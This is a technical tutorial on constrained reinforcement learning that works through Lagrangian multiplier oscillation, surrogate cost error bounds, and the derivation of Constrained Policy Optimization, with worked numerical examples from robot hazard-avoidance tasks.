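# Trust-region, projection and barrier methods for constrained reinforcement learning

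## The constrained problem and the standard Lagrangian approach

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the reward for the task and adds a second signal, the cost, for things that should not happen along the way, such as a robot arm hitting the people or equipment around it. It also limits how much cost the agent may accumulate on average.

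A designer could instead subtract a fixed penalty from the reward whenever something bad happens. But Ray, Achiam and Amodei point out in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that nobody can work out before training which penalty will produce a desired level of safety. The agent will be unsafe if the penalty is too small, and may learn nothing if the penalty is too large. By setting a limit, the designer states the requirement directly and leaves the weighting to the algorithm.

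### Costs, limits and feasible policies

The standard formulation is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). At each time step $t$ the agent observes a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$, and receives a reward $r_t$ and a cost $c_t$. The environment then moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its reward return and cost return are expected discounted totals,

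$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big], \qquad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later steps count for less. The problem is to maximise $J_R(\pi)$ subject to $J_C(\pi) \le d$, where $d$ is the limit. A policy that meets the limit is feasible. The slack, $d - J_C$, is the room it has left, and it is negative when the policy breaks the limit. A CMDP may have several costs, each with its own limit, but one is enough to explain nearly everything that follows.

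For example, in one task from OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated tasks, a wheeled robot earns reward for reaching a series of goal positions on a floor with hazard zones. Each step inside a hazard incurs a cost of 1. Episodes last 1,000 steps, and Ray and colleagues set a limit of 25 on the undiscounted sum of costs per episode. A feasible policy therefore spends at most 2.5% of its steps in hazards on average. A policy with an average total cost of 40 has a slack of −15.

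A limit on expected total cost still allows individual episodes with high costs. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) note in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* that it treats rare severe events and frequent mild ones alike. In one car-robot experiment in *Saute RL* (2022), a standard training method had a mean cost of 16.65 per episode, but about one episode in ten had a cost of 51 or more.

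Linear programming solves a CMDP exactly when there are few states and actions and the model of the environment is known. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) describes this formulation, in which the unknowns are the discounted shares of time that the agent spends on each state-action pair, and both returns are linear in those shares. With a neural-network policy, the returns are non-linear in the parameters $\theta$, and the algorithms can estimate them only from sampled experience. They therefore collect a batch of experience, change the policy a little, and repeat.

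### How a policy update works

Each update needs to know which actions did better than usual. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onwards under policy $\pi$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same quantity when the agent takes action $a$ first. The advantage is the difference,

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

Rewards and costs each have their own version, $A_R$ and $A_C$. Suppose the robot stands beside a hazard and expects a further cost of 6 under its present policy. If cutting straight across would bring that to 9, the cost advantage of cutting across is +3. (The same advantages, averaged over the states that a new policy visits, also give the exact difference between its return and the old one's.)

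The policy gradient is the direction in parameter space that raises the reward return fastest. Up to a constant factor it is

$$g = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)\, A_R(s,a)\big],$$

so a step along $g$ makes actions with positive advantage more likely. Putting $A_C$ in place of $A_R$ gives the gradient of the cost. Neither gradient settles how far to go. The data come from the old policy, and after a large change they describe the new one badly.

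Trust-region methods measure the size of a change by its effect on behaviour, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new action probabilities:

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a) \log \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they agree. For a choice between two actions, a shift from 50/50 to 57/43 gives a KL divergence of about 0.01. For a small parameter change $\Delta\theta$, the divergence averaged over states is approximately $\tfrac12 \Delta\theta^\top H \Delta\theta$, where $H$ is the Fisher matrix, the matrix of second derivatives of the average divergence at the current parameters. $H$ accounts for the fact that two steps of equal length in $\theta$ can change behaviour by very different amounts.

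Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, built these pieces into the algorithm TRPO. Each update solves

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a|s)}{\pi_{\theta_k}(a|s)} A_R(s,a)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \bar D_{KL}(\pi_{\theta_k}\|\pi_\theta) \le \delta,$$

where $\theta_k$ are the current parameters and the bar marks an average over states. The quantity being maximised is a surrogate: an estimate of the new policy's reward from data that the old policy gathered. The policies that satisfy the KL condition form the trust region, and $\delta$ is its radius, 0.01 in the paper's locomotion experiments. With the surrogate replaced by a straight line and the KL divergence by its quadratic approximation, the solution is

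$$\Delta\theta = \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^\top H^{-1} g}}\; H^{-1} g.$$

TRPO approximates $H^{-1}g$ with the conjugate gradient method, which avoids forming the full matrix, and then runs a line search along the step. The underlying theory guarantees that reward never falls when the update penalizes the largest KL divergence at any state. However, the penalty coefficient grows like $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, a factor of 10,000 at $\gamma = 0.99$, which would make the steps tiny. For practicality, TRPO instead limits the average KL divergence over states to a fixed radius.

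Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) drops $H$ altogether. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, write $\rho_t(\theta)$ for the ratio of new to old probability of the action taken at step $t$, and maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)\big],$$

typically with $\epsilon = 0.2$. Once a good action has become 1.2 times as likely as before, raising its probability further gains nothing. For a bad action the gain stops at 0.8. The minimum makes the clipping one-sided: if the ratio has moved in the harmful direction, the objective still registers the full loss. Ordinary gradient steps suffice, which explains much of PPO's popularity. Clipping discourages large changes without forbidding them, though, so PPO has no trust region in the strict sense.

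### Lagrangian relaxation

TRPO and PPO know nothing about costs. The usual way to add them is Lagrangian relaxation, which moves the limit into the objective with a weight $\nu \ge 0$, the multiplier:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\nu \ge 0}\; J_R(\pi) - \nu\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big).$$

The change to the code is small. PPO-Lagrangian, the most common version, runs PPO on the combined advantage $A_R - \nu A_C$. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) calls the multiplier a learned price of constraint violation and gives an example with $\nu = 4$. In it, an action with reward advantage 5.2 and cost advantage 1.4 scores −0.4, which ranks it below an action with advantages 2.8 and 0.2, which scores 2.0.

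After each batch the algorithm compares the measured cost with the limit and adjusts the price:

$$\nu \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \nu + \alpha\,(J_C - d)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) still describes this adjustment from mean episode cost as the standard rule. Under suitable assumptions the procedure converges to an optimal feasible policy. The proofs, however, require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, which leaves time for many infeasible policies on the way. The starting value matters too. According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), too small a multiplier permits violations during learning, and one that starts too large slows learning down.

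A made-up example illustrates the lag. Let the limit be 25 and $\alpha = 0.04$. Suppose that at each policy update, pursuing reward raises the cost by 10 and each unit of $\nu$ lowers it by 10. The cost then changes by $10(1-\nu)$ per update and stays constant at $\nu = 1$. Training starts with $\nu = 0$ and the cost at the limit.

| Iteration | Cost $J_C$ | Excess $J_C - d$ | New $\nu$ | Change in cost |
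|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 | +10.0 |
| 2 | 35.0 | +10.0 | 0.40 | +6.0 |
| 3 | 41.0 | +16.0 | 1.04 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 40.6 | +15.6 | 1.66 | −6.6 |
| 5 | 34.0 | +9.0 | 2.02 | −10.2 |
| 6 | 23.7 | −1.3 | 1.97 | −9.7 |
| 7 | 14.0 | −11.0 | 1.53 | −5.3 |
| 8 | 8.7 | −16.3 | 0.88 | +1.2 |
| 9 | 9.9 | −15.1 | 0.28 | +7.2 |
| 10 | 17.1 | −7.9 | 0.00 | +10.0 |
| 11 | 27.1 | +2.1 | 0.09 | +9.1 |

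The multiplier reaches its balancing value of 1 at iteration 3, when the cost is already 16 over the limit, and it keeps rising as long as any excess remains. By the time the cost is back under the limit, at iteration 6, the multiplier is nearly twice its balancing value, and the cost falls to 8.7. This is further below the limit than necessary, which usually reduces the reward. Then the multiplier falls and the cycle repeats. The excesses in the first ten iterations add up to 50.6, a total called the cost regret.

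Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain the pattern in the language of control engineering. The multiplier is a running sum of past excesses, which makes the update an integral controller, and a badly tuned integral controller trails the quantity it controls by a quarter of a cycle. In the table the cost peaks at iteration 3 and the multiplier at iteration 5, in a cycle of about ten. They also review an older analysis by Platt and Barr, which treats the updates as continuous in time and the limit as an equality. In the present notation the parameters then obey

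$$\ddot\theta + A\,\dot\theta + \alpha\,(J_C - d)\,\nabla J_C = 0, \qquad A = \nu \nabla^2 J_C - \nabla^2 J_R.$$

This equation describes an oscillator damped only by the curvature of the two returns. The invented example has no curvature, so it is undamped. Real training usually has some damping, along with sampling noise.

A larger $\alpha$ shortens the swings, but Stooke and colleagues found that it eventually lowers reward because the multiplier jumps between extremes. Their remedy adds a term proportional to the current excess and another that responds to rising cost. In the example above, adding 0.05 times the current excess to $\nu$ cuts the peak from 41 to 36 and raises the trough from 8.7 to 22.7, after which the cost settles near the limit. The cost regret falls to about 30. This change takes very little code, but the policy still has to exceed the limit before the proportional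 term acts. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) extends this approach with a controller that also estimates and cancels disturbances.

Oscillating multipliers are still a problem. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) links them to repeated sampling of policies with both high reward and high risk. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the oscillation gets worse when a network computes a separate multiplier for each state.

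### Feasible throughout, or feasible at the end

How much the swings matter depends on where training happens. Milosevic and colleagues distinguish two aims that the literature often conflates. Safe exploration requires every policy, including the first, to be feasible, so that $J_C(\pi_k) \le d$ at every iteration $k$. Safe convergence requires only the final policy to be feasible. A robot that learns on a factory floor needs safe exploration. If it learns in a simulator and is deployed afterwards, safe convergence may be enough, and a Lagrangian method that eventually stops oscillating is then a reasonable choice.

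The course of training can still affect the final policy. Milosevic and colleagues argue that a neural-network policy that reaches the limit too early, or oscillates around it, may end in a poor local optimum or fail to meet the limit at the end of training. The training run in the table would count as unsafe if it stopped at iteration 5 but safe if it stopped at iteration 6.

The main alternatives try to control the cost within each update, so that they depend less on a multiplier adjusting quickly enough. Trust-region methods, beginning with *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017), add a second constraint to the TRPO update, a limit on the new policy's estimated cost. Projection methods take the reward step first and then move to the nearest policy whose estimated cost is within the limit. First-order methods avoid second derivatives, either by solving for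 the best action probabilities and fitting the network to them, or by adding a cost penalty to PPO's clipped objective. Log-barrier methods add a term to the objective or to the definition of the trust region that falls without bound as the cost approaches the limit. Lyapunov methods turn the single limit on the total cost into a condition that the policy must meet at each state.

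## Predicting a new policy's cost from old data

To keep every policy feasible, an algorithm must estimate a candidate policy's cost before adopting it. Running the candidate would measure its cost, but any violation would already have happened. The algorithm can instead use the old policy's data, for instance by weighting each recorded episode by how much more likely it is under the new policy. This weight is the product of one probability ratio per step. If each action in a 1,000-step episode becomes 1% more likely, the episode's weight is about 21,000, and a handful of episodes dominate the estimate. Achiam and colleagues designed their constrained update around a simpler estimate that uses one ratio at a time and has a bound on its error.

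### The performance difference identity

The estimate starts from an exact formula. Let $d^\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t P(s_t = s \mid \pi)$ be the discounted share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved that for any two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$

$$J_C(\pi') - J_C(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi'},\, a\sim\pi'}\big[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\big].$$

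The proof uses a telescoping sum. On average, the old policy's cost advantage at step $t$ equals $c_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, where $V$ is the old policy's expected remaining cost. Summing these terms along an episode of the new policy, with each discounted by $\gamma^t$, cancels every $V$ except the first. This leaves the new policy's total discounted cost minus the old policy's expected cost from the same starting state.

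An algorithm can estimate the advantages on the right-hand side from old data. It cannot do the same for $d^{\pi'}$, the states that the new policy would visit. The remedy is to put the old policy's states in their place:

$$J_C(\pi') \approx J_C(\pi) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi},\, a\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi'(a|s)}{\pi(a|s)}\, A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\right].$$

This is the surrogate cost. Replacing $A_C$ with $A_R$ gives the surrogate reward, which TRPO maximises up to constants. Kakade and Langford showed that the surrogate and the true return have the same slope at the current policy, so as the policy change gets smaller, the surrogate's error shrinks faster than the change does.

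In an invented task, a robot on an open floor can enter a narrow passage, and it returns to the open floor one step later. In the passage it drives either carefully, at no cost, or carelessly, at a cost of 1. The old policy enters with probability 0.1 and drives carelessly with probability 0.1, so its cost return at $\gamma = 0.99$ is 0.90. If a new policy raises both probabilities to 0.15, a KL divergence of about 0.01, the surrogate cost is 1.76 and the true cost is 1.94. The surrogate is too low because it weights the extra carelessness by the old share of time in the passage, 9%, when the new share is 13%. If both probabilities rise to 0.2 instead, the error grows from 0.18 to 0.68, so doubling the change in the probabilities nearly quadruples the error.

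### How wrong the surrogate can be

The surrogate differs from the truth only in its weighting of states, so its error is exactly

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s \big(d^{\pi'}(s) - d^{\pi}(s)\big)\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'}\big[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\big].$$

Achiam and colleagues bound this in two steps. They first replace the expected advantage at each state by its largest absolute value over all states,

$$\epsilon = \max_s \big|\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'}[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)]\big|.$$

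The total variation distance, $D_{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac12\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$, measures the shift in visited states. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The error is at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ times $D_{TV}(d^{\pi'}, d^{\pi})$.

The second step bounds that shift by the change in the policy:

$$D_{TV}(d^{\pi'}, d^{\pi}) \le \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}}\big[D_{TV}(\pi', \pi)[s]\big].$$

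The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the discounted length of an episode. If the two policies choose differently at one step, they may reach different states and never meet again, so one divergence can affect all the time that remains. In matrix form, with $P_\pi$ for the transition probabilities under $\pi$, the shift is $\gamma(I-\gamma P_{\pi'})^{-1}(P_{\pi'}-P_\pi)\,d^\pi$, and the inverse matrix supplies the factor. Combining the two steps gives

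$$|\text{error}| \;\le\; \frac{2\gamma\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}}\big[D_{TV}(\pi', \pi)[s]\big].$$

For the robot in the passage, $\epsilon$ and the average total variation distance are both 0.05. The bound is 49.5, while the actual error is 0.18. Even a robot that entered at every opportunity and always drove carelessly would have a cost return of only 49.7. Nearly all of the looseness comes from the second step, which allows for a shift of 4.95 when the real one is 0.04. The real shift is small because the robot returns to the open floor after every visit, so its divergences do not last.

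For example, a robot might be able to leave a safe room by a one-way door into a yard. The old policy never uses the door and would incur no cost in the yard. The new policy goes through the door with probability 0.001 per step and, once outside, incurs a cost of 1 at every step. The surrogate predicts no extra cost because the old policy's data contain no visits to the yard. The true cost return is 9.0 and the bound is 19.8. As the probability of using the door shrinks, the true error approaches half of the bound. Therefore, no formula built only from $\gamma$, $\epsilon$ and the average policy change can improve on this bound by more than a factor of two. Any greater improvement has to use some knowledge of the environment.

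### The worst-case violation in numbers

Trust-region methods limit the KL divergence, and Pinsker's inequality, $D_{TV} \le \sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$, converts one measure into the other. The square root of an average is at least the average of the square roots, so an average KL divergence of at most $\delta$ keeps the average total variation distance at or below $\sqrt{\delta/2}$. Now take an update that holds the surrogate cost at or under $d$ and the average KL divergence at or under $\delta$. Achiam and colleagues conclude that

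$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \;\le\; d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The same expression, with the reward version of $\epsilon$, limits how far the reward return can fall in a TRPO update.

With $\delta = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 1$, the permitted excess is about 1,400. If the cost is at most 1 per step, no policy's discounted total can exceed 100, so the guarantee doesn't rule out any policy. The next table repeats the calculation for other discount factors, keeping $\epsilon = 1$.

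| $\gamma$ | Largest possible total cost | Permitted excess at $\delta = 0.01$ | $\delta$ for a permitted excess of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 12.7 | $6\times10^{-5}$ |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1,400 | $5\times10^{-9}$ |
| 0.995 | 200 | 5,630 | $3\times10^{-10}$ |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 141,000 | $5\times10^{-13}$ |

The third row has the settings of Achiam and colleagues' own experiments, in which the limits ranged from 0.1 to 10.

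The bound's form is more useful than its numerical value. The permitted excess is proportional to the square root of the trust-region radius $\delta$, so halving the excess requires cutting $\delta$ to a quarter. Halving $1-\gamma$, which doubles the effective length of the task, roughly quadruples the excess. Because the excess is measured from the limit $d$ rather than from the previous policy's cost, violations do not accumulate across updates as long as each update can bring the surrogate cost down to $d$. These results assume exact advantages and an exact solution of the update, but both are approximate in training.

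Keeping $\epsilon$ at 1 makes the last column somewhat pessimistic. A policy that changes little at every state also has a small $\epsilon$, which is why the error in the passage example grew with the square of the change. But limiting the average KL divergence does not ensure a small change at every state. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) give a short proof in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*. If the new policy differs from the old by a KL divergence of 1 in one state, which arises with probability $p$, and agrees with it everywhere else, then the expected divergence is $p$, which can be arbitrarily small, while the largest stays at 1. This matters for safety because a reasonable policy often seldom visits dangerous states.

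### The fully guaranteed update

The bounds also yield an update that never breaks the limit, at least when the advantages are exact. Writing $\bar D$ for the average KL divergence from the current policy $\pi_k$, and $\hat J_C(\pi)$ for the surrogate cost of a candidate policy $\pi$, Achiam and colleagues solve

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_R^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big] - \alpha\sqrt{\bar D}$$

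$$\text{subject to}\quad \hat J_C(\pi) + \beta\sqrt{\bar D} \;\le\; d.$$

The two extra terms account for the worst-case errors of the surrogates. If the coefficients are large enough, the reward return never falls and every policy is feasible, as long as the first one is. The problem always has a solution, because keeping the current policy satisfies the constraint.

The update also barely changes the policy. The bound requires $\beta = \sqrt2\,\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is about 14,000 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 1$. With a slack of 10, the average KL divergence can then be at most about $5\times10^{-7}$, even in a direction that leaves the surrogate cost unchanged. In a choice between two actions, this allows a move from 50/50 to 50.05/49.95, where the usual radius of 0.01 allows 57/43. A policy already at its limit has no slack, and can move only in directions that lower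 the surrogate cost faster than the safety margin grows. The reward penalty causes a similar problem. For small steps, the gain in surrogate reward and the penalty both grow in proportion to the length of the step, so if a fixed $\alpha$ is too large, the best update leaves the policy unchanged.

Updates with a guarantee for reward alone are almost as slow. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) solves a TRPO-style update that penalises total variation with the theoretical coefficient. The update changes the action probabilities at any state by at most $(1-\gamma)/(8\gamma)$, or 0.0013 at $\gamma = 0.99$. A policy that chooses between two actions with equal probability would need nearly 400 such updates before it always chose the same one.

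Kakade and Langford had faced the same difficulty in 2002 with conservative policy iteration, which mixes a small fraction of an improved policy into the current one. If returns are scaled to run from 0 to the maximum reward, and the improved policy's average advantage is a tenth of that maximum, their rule gives the improved policy a weight of 0.00025 at $\gamma = 0.99$. The agent then follows it on about one step in 4,000. According to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025), no version of this algorithm for function approximators, such as neural networks, yet keeps the guarantee at each step.

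The practical algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), replaces both penalty terms with a fixed trust region. This allows steps long enough to learn from, but the new policy may violate the constraints by up to the worst-case amount above.

### Later bounds

Most practical algorithms replace the plain advantage with generalised advantage estimation, which blends estimates over many time spans. A parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 sets how much weight the longer spans get. The blend reduces noise but adds some bias. *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2022) extends the reward and cost bounds to surrogates that use this estimator, and bases its projection method, CUP, on the extended bounds. At $\lambda = 0$ these reduce to the bound of Achiam and colleagues.

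For larger $\lambda$ the new bound is usually weaker. Its coefficient simplifies to the old one multiplied by $(1-\lambda)\big(1+\gamma\lambda(|S|-1)\big)$, where $|S|$ is the number of states. With $\lambda = 0.95$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and the same $\epsilon$, the new coefficient is larger than the old one in any task with more than 21 states, and 47 times as large with 1,000 states. In robot tasks, which have continuous states, the factor is infinite. The result gives a formal basis for what practitioners already did, but it does not make the guarantee more usable.

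A total variation distance cannot exceed 1, so the shift in visited states can be capped at 1. This cuts the original error bound to $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or 200 in the example that gave 1,400. Two papers on language models, where each token of a text is an action, apply the same idea to reward. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a bound that grows linearly with the length of the text instead of with its square. Li and colleagues consider a text of 4,096 tokens with a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 per token and a largest possible reward of 1. The classical error bound in this case is 1,677. With some further information about the divergence over the whole text, their best bound is 8.2, or 4.1 if the total variation distances are also known to be small. These bounds are much tighter but still exceed the largest possible reward.

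For tasks that run indefinitely, the quantity of interest is often the long-run average cost per step. Zhang and Ross (2021), in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*, proved that the discounted bounds are uninformative for this quantity because they diverge as $\gamma$ approaches 1, even after rescaling to a per-step average. Their replacement uses information about the environment that the discounted bounds lack, in the form of Kemeny's constant $\kappa$, the average number of steps that a policy needs to reach a state drawn at random from its own long-run distribution. The shift in visited states is at most $\kappa^* - 1$ times the average policy change, where $\kappa^*$ is the largest such constant over all policies. In the passage example, $\kappa$ is below 2 for every policy, so the bound on the shift is 0.05, close to the true value of 0.04. However,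 $\kappa^*$ depends on the full transition matrix, and Zhang and Ross's practical algorithm also uses a fixed trust region.

In *ACPO*, Agnihotri, Jain and Luo (2023) extended the average-case analysis to constrained problems. They replaced $\kappa^* - 1$ with the largest value of $(1-\lambda_i)^{-1/2}$, where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the transition matrix other than 1, and they describe the result as tighter. As stated, this factor is too small for environments that mix slowly. Suppose the door to the yard now works both ways. The robot drifts out by accident with probability 0.001 per step and finds its way back with probability 0.01. If it also starts to use the door deliberately on one step in a thousand, its long-run share of time in the yard rises from 9% to 17%. That shift is 83 times the average policy change. Zhang and Ross's factor of 91 is large enough to bound it,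 but the eigenvalue factor is only 9.5.

### Comparing bounds between papers

The powers of $1-\gamma$ in these results depend partly on how each paper scales its returns. Kakade and Langford multiply all values by $1-\gamma$, so a return is a weighted average reward per step instead of a total. Their identity looks the same as the one above, but with $\gamma = 0.99$, an $\epsilon$ of 1 in total cost becomes 0.01 on their scale. Schulman and colleagues keep returns as totals and use unnormalised state weights that sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the factor disappears from their surrogate. A bound with $(1-\gamma)^2$ in one paper may therefore be the same result as a bound with $1-\gamma$ in another.

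Sometimes the difference is a mistake. In a preprint of *CUP*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022) claimed to improve on Achiam and colleagues' bound by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, with returns on the same scale. The one-way door rules this out, since the claimed formula permits an error of 0.2 where the true error is 9.0. The published version omits the claim. Dividing each bound by the largest return possible in the task gives a comparison that does not depend on scaling. For the example with $\gamma = 0.99$, the ratio is 14 whether the cost is a total (1,400 against 100) or a per-step average (14 against 1).

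## Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) adds one condition to the TRPO update: the surrogate cost of the new policy must not exceed the limit. With $\bar D$ again for the average KL divergence from the current policy $\pi_k$ and $\hat J_C(\pi)$ for the surrogate cost, Achiam and colleagues state each update as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_R^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]$$

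$$\text{subject to}\quad \hat J_C(\pi) \le d, \qquad \bar D \le \delta.$$

Solving this exactly for a neural network is impractical, so CPO solves a simplified version and then checks the answer against the original conditions. Newer methods still start from this update. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), for example, uses the same surrogates and trust region.

### From a batch of data to a small problem

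Each iteration begins with a batch of episodes under the current policy, 50,000 or 100,000 time steps in the 2017 experiments. The average cost of these episodes gives an estimate of $J_C(\pi_k)$, and therefore of the slack, $z = d - J_C(\pi_k)$. The algorithm fits two value networks, one for reward and one for cost, and uses them to estimate the advantages. From the advantages it computes the gradient of the surrogate reward, $g$, and the gradient of the surrogate cost, $a$. (In the update formulas below, $a$ stands for this gradient and not for an action.)

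With TRPO's linear and quadratic approximations, and with $H$ again the Fisher matrix, the update becomes

$$\max_{\Delta\theta}\; g^\top\Delta\theta \quad\text{subject to}\quad a^\top\Delta\theta \le z, \qquad \tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^\top H\,\Delta\theta \le \delta.$$

The length of $g$ does not affect the best step, but the length of $a$ does, because $a^\top\Delta\theta$ has to predict the change in cost in the same units as the slack. If the estimate of $a$ is twice as long as it should be and the policy is over its limit, CPO will lower the cost by only half the necessary amount. When Achiam and colleagues estimated cost advantages for their more complex robots without discounting the longer time spans, the cost gradient came out much too large and the algorithm took unsafe steps. They therefore set the parameter $\lambda$ of generalised advantage estimation to 0.5 for costs, but kept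 it at 0.95 for rewards.

### A two-parameter example

An example with two parameters shows what the extra condition does. Let $H$ be the identity matrix and $\delta = 0.5$, so that the trust region is a circle of radius 1 around the current parameters. Let $g = (3,4)$, $a = (1,0)$ and the slack be 0.2. Increasing the first parameter raises both reward and cost, while increasing the second raises only reward.

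TRPO ignores the cost and goes as far as it can along $g$, to $(0.6, 0.8)$. The predicted reward gain is $3\times0.6 + 4\times0.8 = 5$. The cost rises by 0.6, which overshoots the limit by 0.4.

For CPO, the limit is a vertical line at 0.2 on the first axis, and every step to its right is infeasible. The best feasible step is the upper of the two points where the line crosses the circle, $(0.2, 0.98)$. Its reward gain is $3\times0.2 + 4\times0.98 = 4.52$, so avoiding the overshoot reduces the gain by about a tenth.

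### The dual problem and its cases

A real policy has thousands of parameters, and no one can read the solution off a drawing. CPO introduces a multiplier for each condition, $\lambda$ for the trust region and $\nu$ for the cost. For given multipliers, the best step is

$$\Delta\theta = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,H^{-1}(g - \nu a).$$

Substituting this back leaves a problem in the multipliers alone, called the dual:

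$$\min_{\lambda > 0,\;\nu\ge0}\;\; \frac{q - 2\nu r + \nu^2 s}{2\lambda} + \nu z + \lambda\delta,$$

$$q = g^\top H^{-1} g, \qquad r = g^\top H^{-1} a, \qquad s = a^\top H^{-1} a.$$

With one cost there are two unknowns, however large the network is. Each further cost adds one more. The simplified update is convex, so the dual gives its exact solution whenever some step satisfies both conditions with room to spare. (In the general dual that Achiam and colleagues print, the last term is half as large. That version belongs to a trust region written without the factor $\tfrac12$. Combined with the factor, it would make the steps too short by a factor of $\sqrt2$.)

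For a single cost the dual has a closed-form solution. In the geometry that $H$ defines, the trust region has radius $\sqrt{2\delta}$, and the limit is a flat surface at distance $|z|/\sqrt{s}$ from the current policy. There are four cases:

- The slack is positive and the limit lies beyond the trust region. Every step in the region is feasible, so $\nu = 0$ and CPO takes the TRPO step.
- The limit cuts through the trust region, but the TRPO step stays on the feasible side. Again $\nu = 0$.
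- The limit cuts through the trust region and the TRPO step would cross it or fail to get back under it. Then

$$\lambda = \sqrt{\frac{q - r^2/s}{2\delta - z^2/s}}, \qquad \nu = \frac{r - \lambda z}{s}.$$

- The slack is negative and the limit lies beyond the trust region. No step of the permitted size is feasible, and CPO takes a recovery step, which only lowers the cost.

When both conditions bind, the step has a simple structure. Inserting the formula for $\nu$ gives

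$$\Delta\theta = \frac{z}{s}\,H^{-1}a \;+\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(H^{-1}g - \frac{r}{s}\,H^{-1}a\Big).$$

The first term is the shortest move to the limit. The second runs along the limit in the direction that raises reward fastest, until it reaches the edge of the trust region. In the example, the first term is $(0.2, 0)$ and the second is $(0, 0.98)$.

The next table solves the example for other values of the slack.

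| Slack before the step | $\nu$ | Step | Predicted reward gain | Predicted slack after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0 | (0.60, 0.80) | 5.00 | 1.4 |
| 0.6 | 0 | (0.60, 0.80) | 5.00 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 1.25 | (0.40, 0.92) | 4.87 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 2.18 | (0.20, 0.98) | 4.52 | 0 |
| 0 | 3.00 | (0, 1.00) | 4.00 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 5.31 | (−0.50, 0.87) | 1.96 | 0 |

The multiplier is the rate at which reward would increase with extra slack. At a slack of 0.2, a small increase would add 2.18 units of reward per unit of slack. In the last row, the policy already exceeds the limit, but one step can still bring it back and gain some reward. Below a slack of −1, no single step can meet the limit, so the only option is a recovery step.

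### Fresh multipliers and learned multipliers

Lagrangian methods also move along a combination of $g$ and $a$. For their 2017 comparison, Achiam and colleagues built a primal-dual method that differs from CPO almost entirely in how it sets the multiplier. It takes the longest step the trust region allows along $H^{-1}(g - \nu a)$, stores $\nu$ between updates, and adjusts it by the usual Lagrangian rule.

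In the example, with a slack of 0.2, this method takes the same step as CPO if its stored multiplier is 2.18. With $\nu = 1$ it steps to $(0.45, 0.89)$ and overshoots the limit by 0.25. With $\nu = 5$ it steps to $(-0.45, 0.89)$, lowering the cost unnecessarily and gaining only 2.24. Because the measured cost is below the limit, the adjustment rule lowers the multiplier, even if the next step will overshoot. CPO calculates the multiplier from the current gradients and slack, so the multiplier can go from 0 to 3 in a single update.

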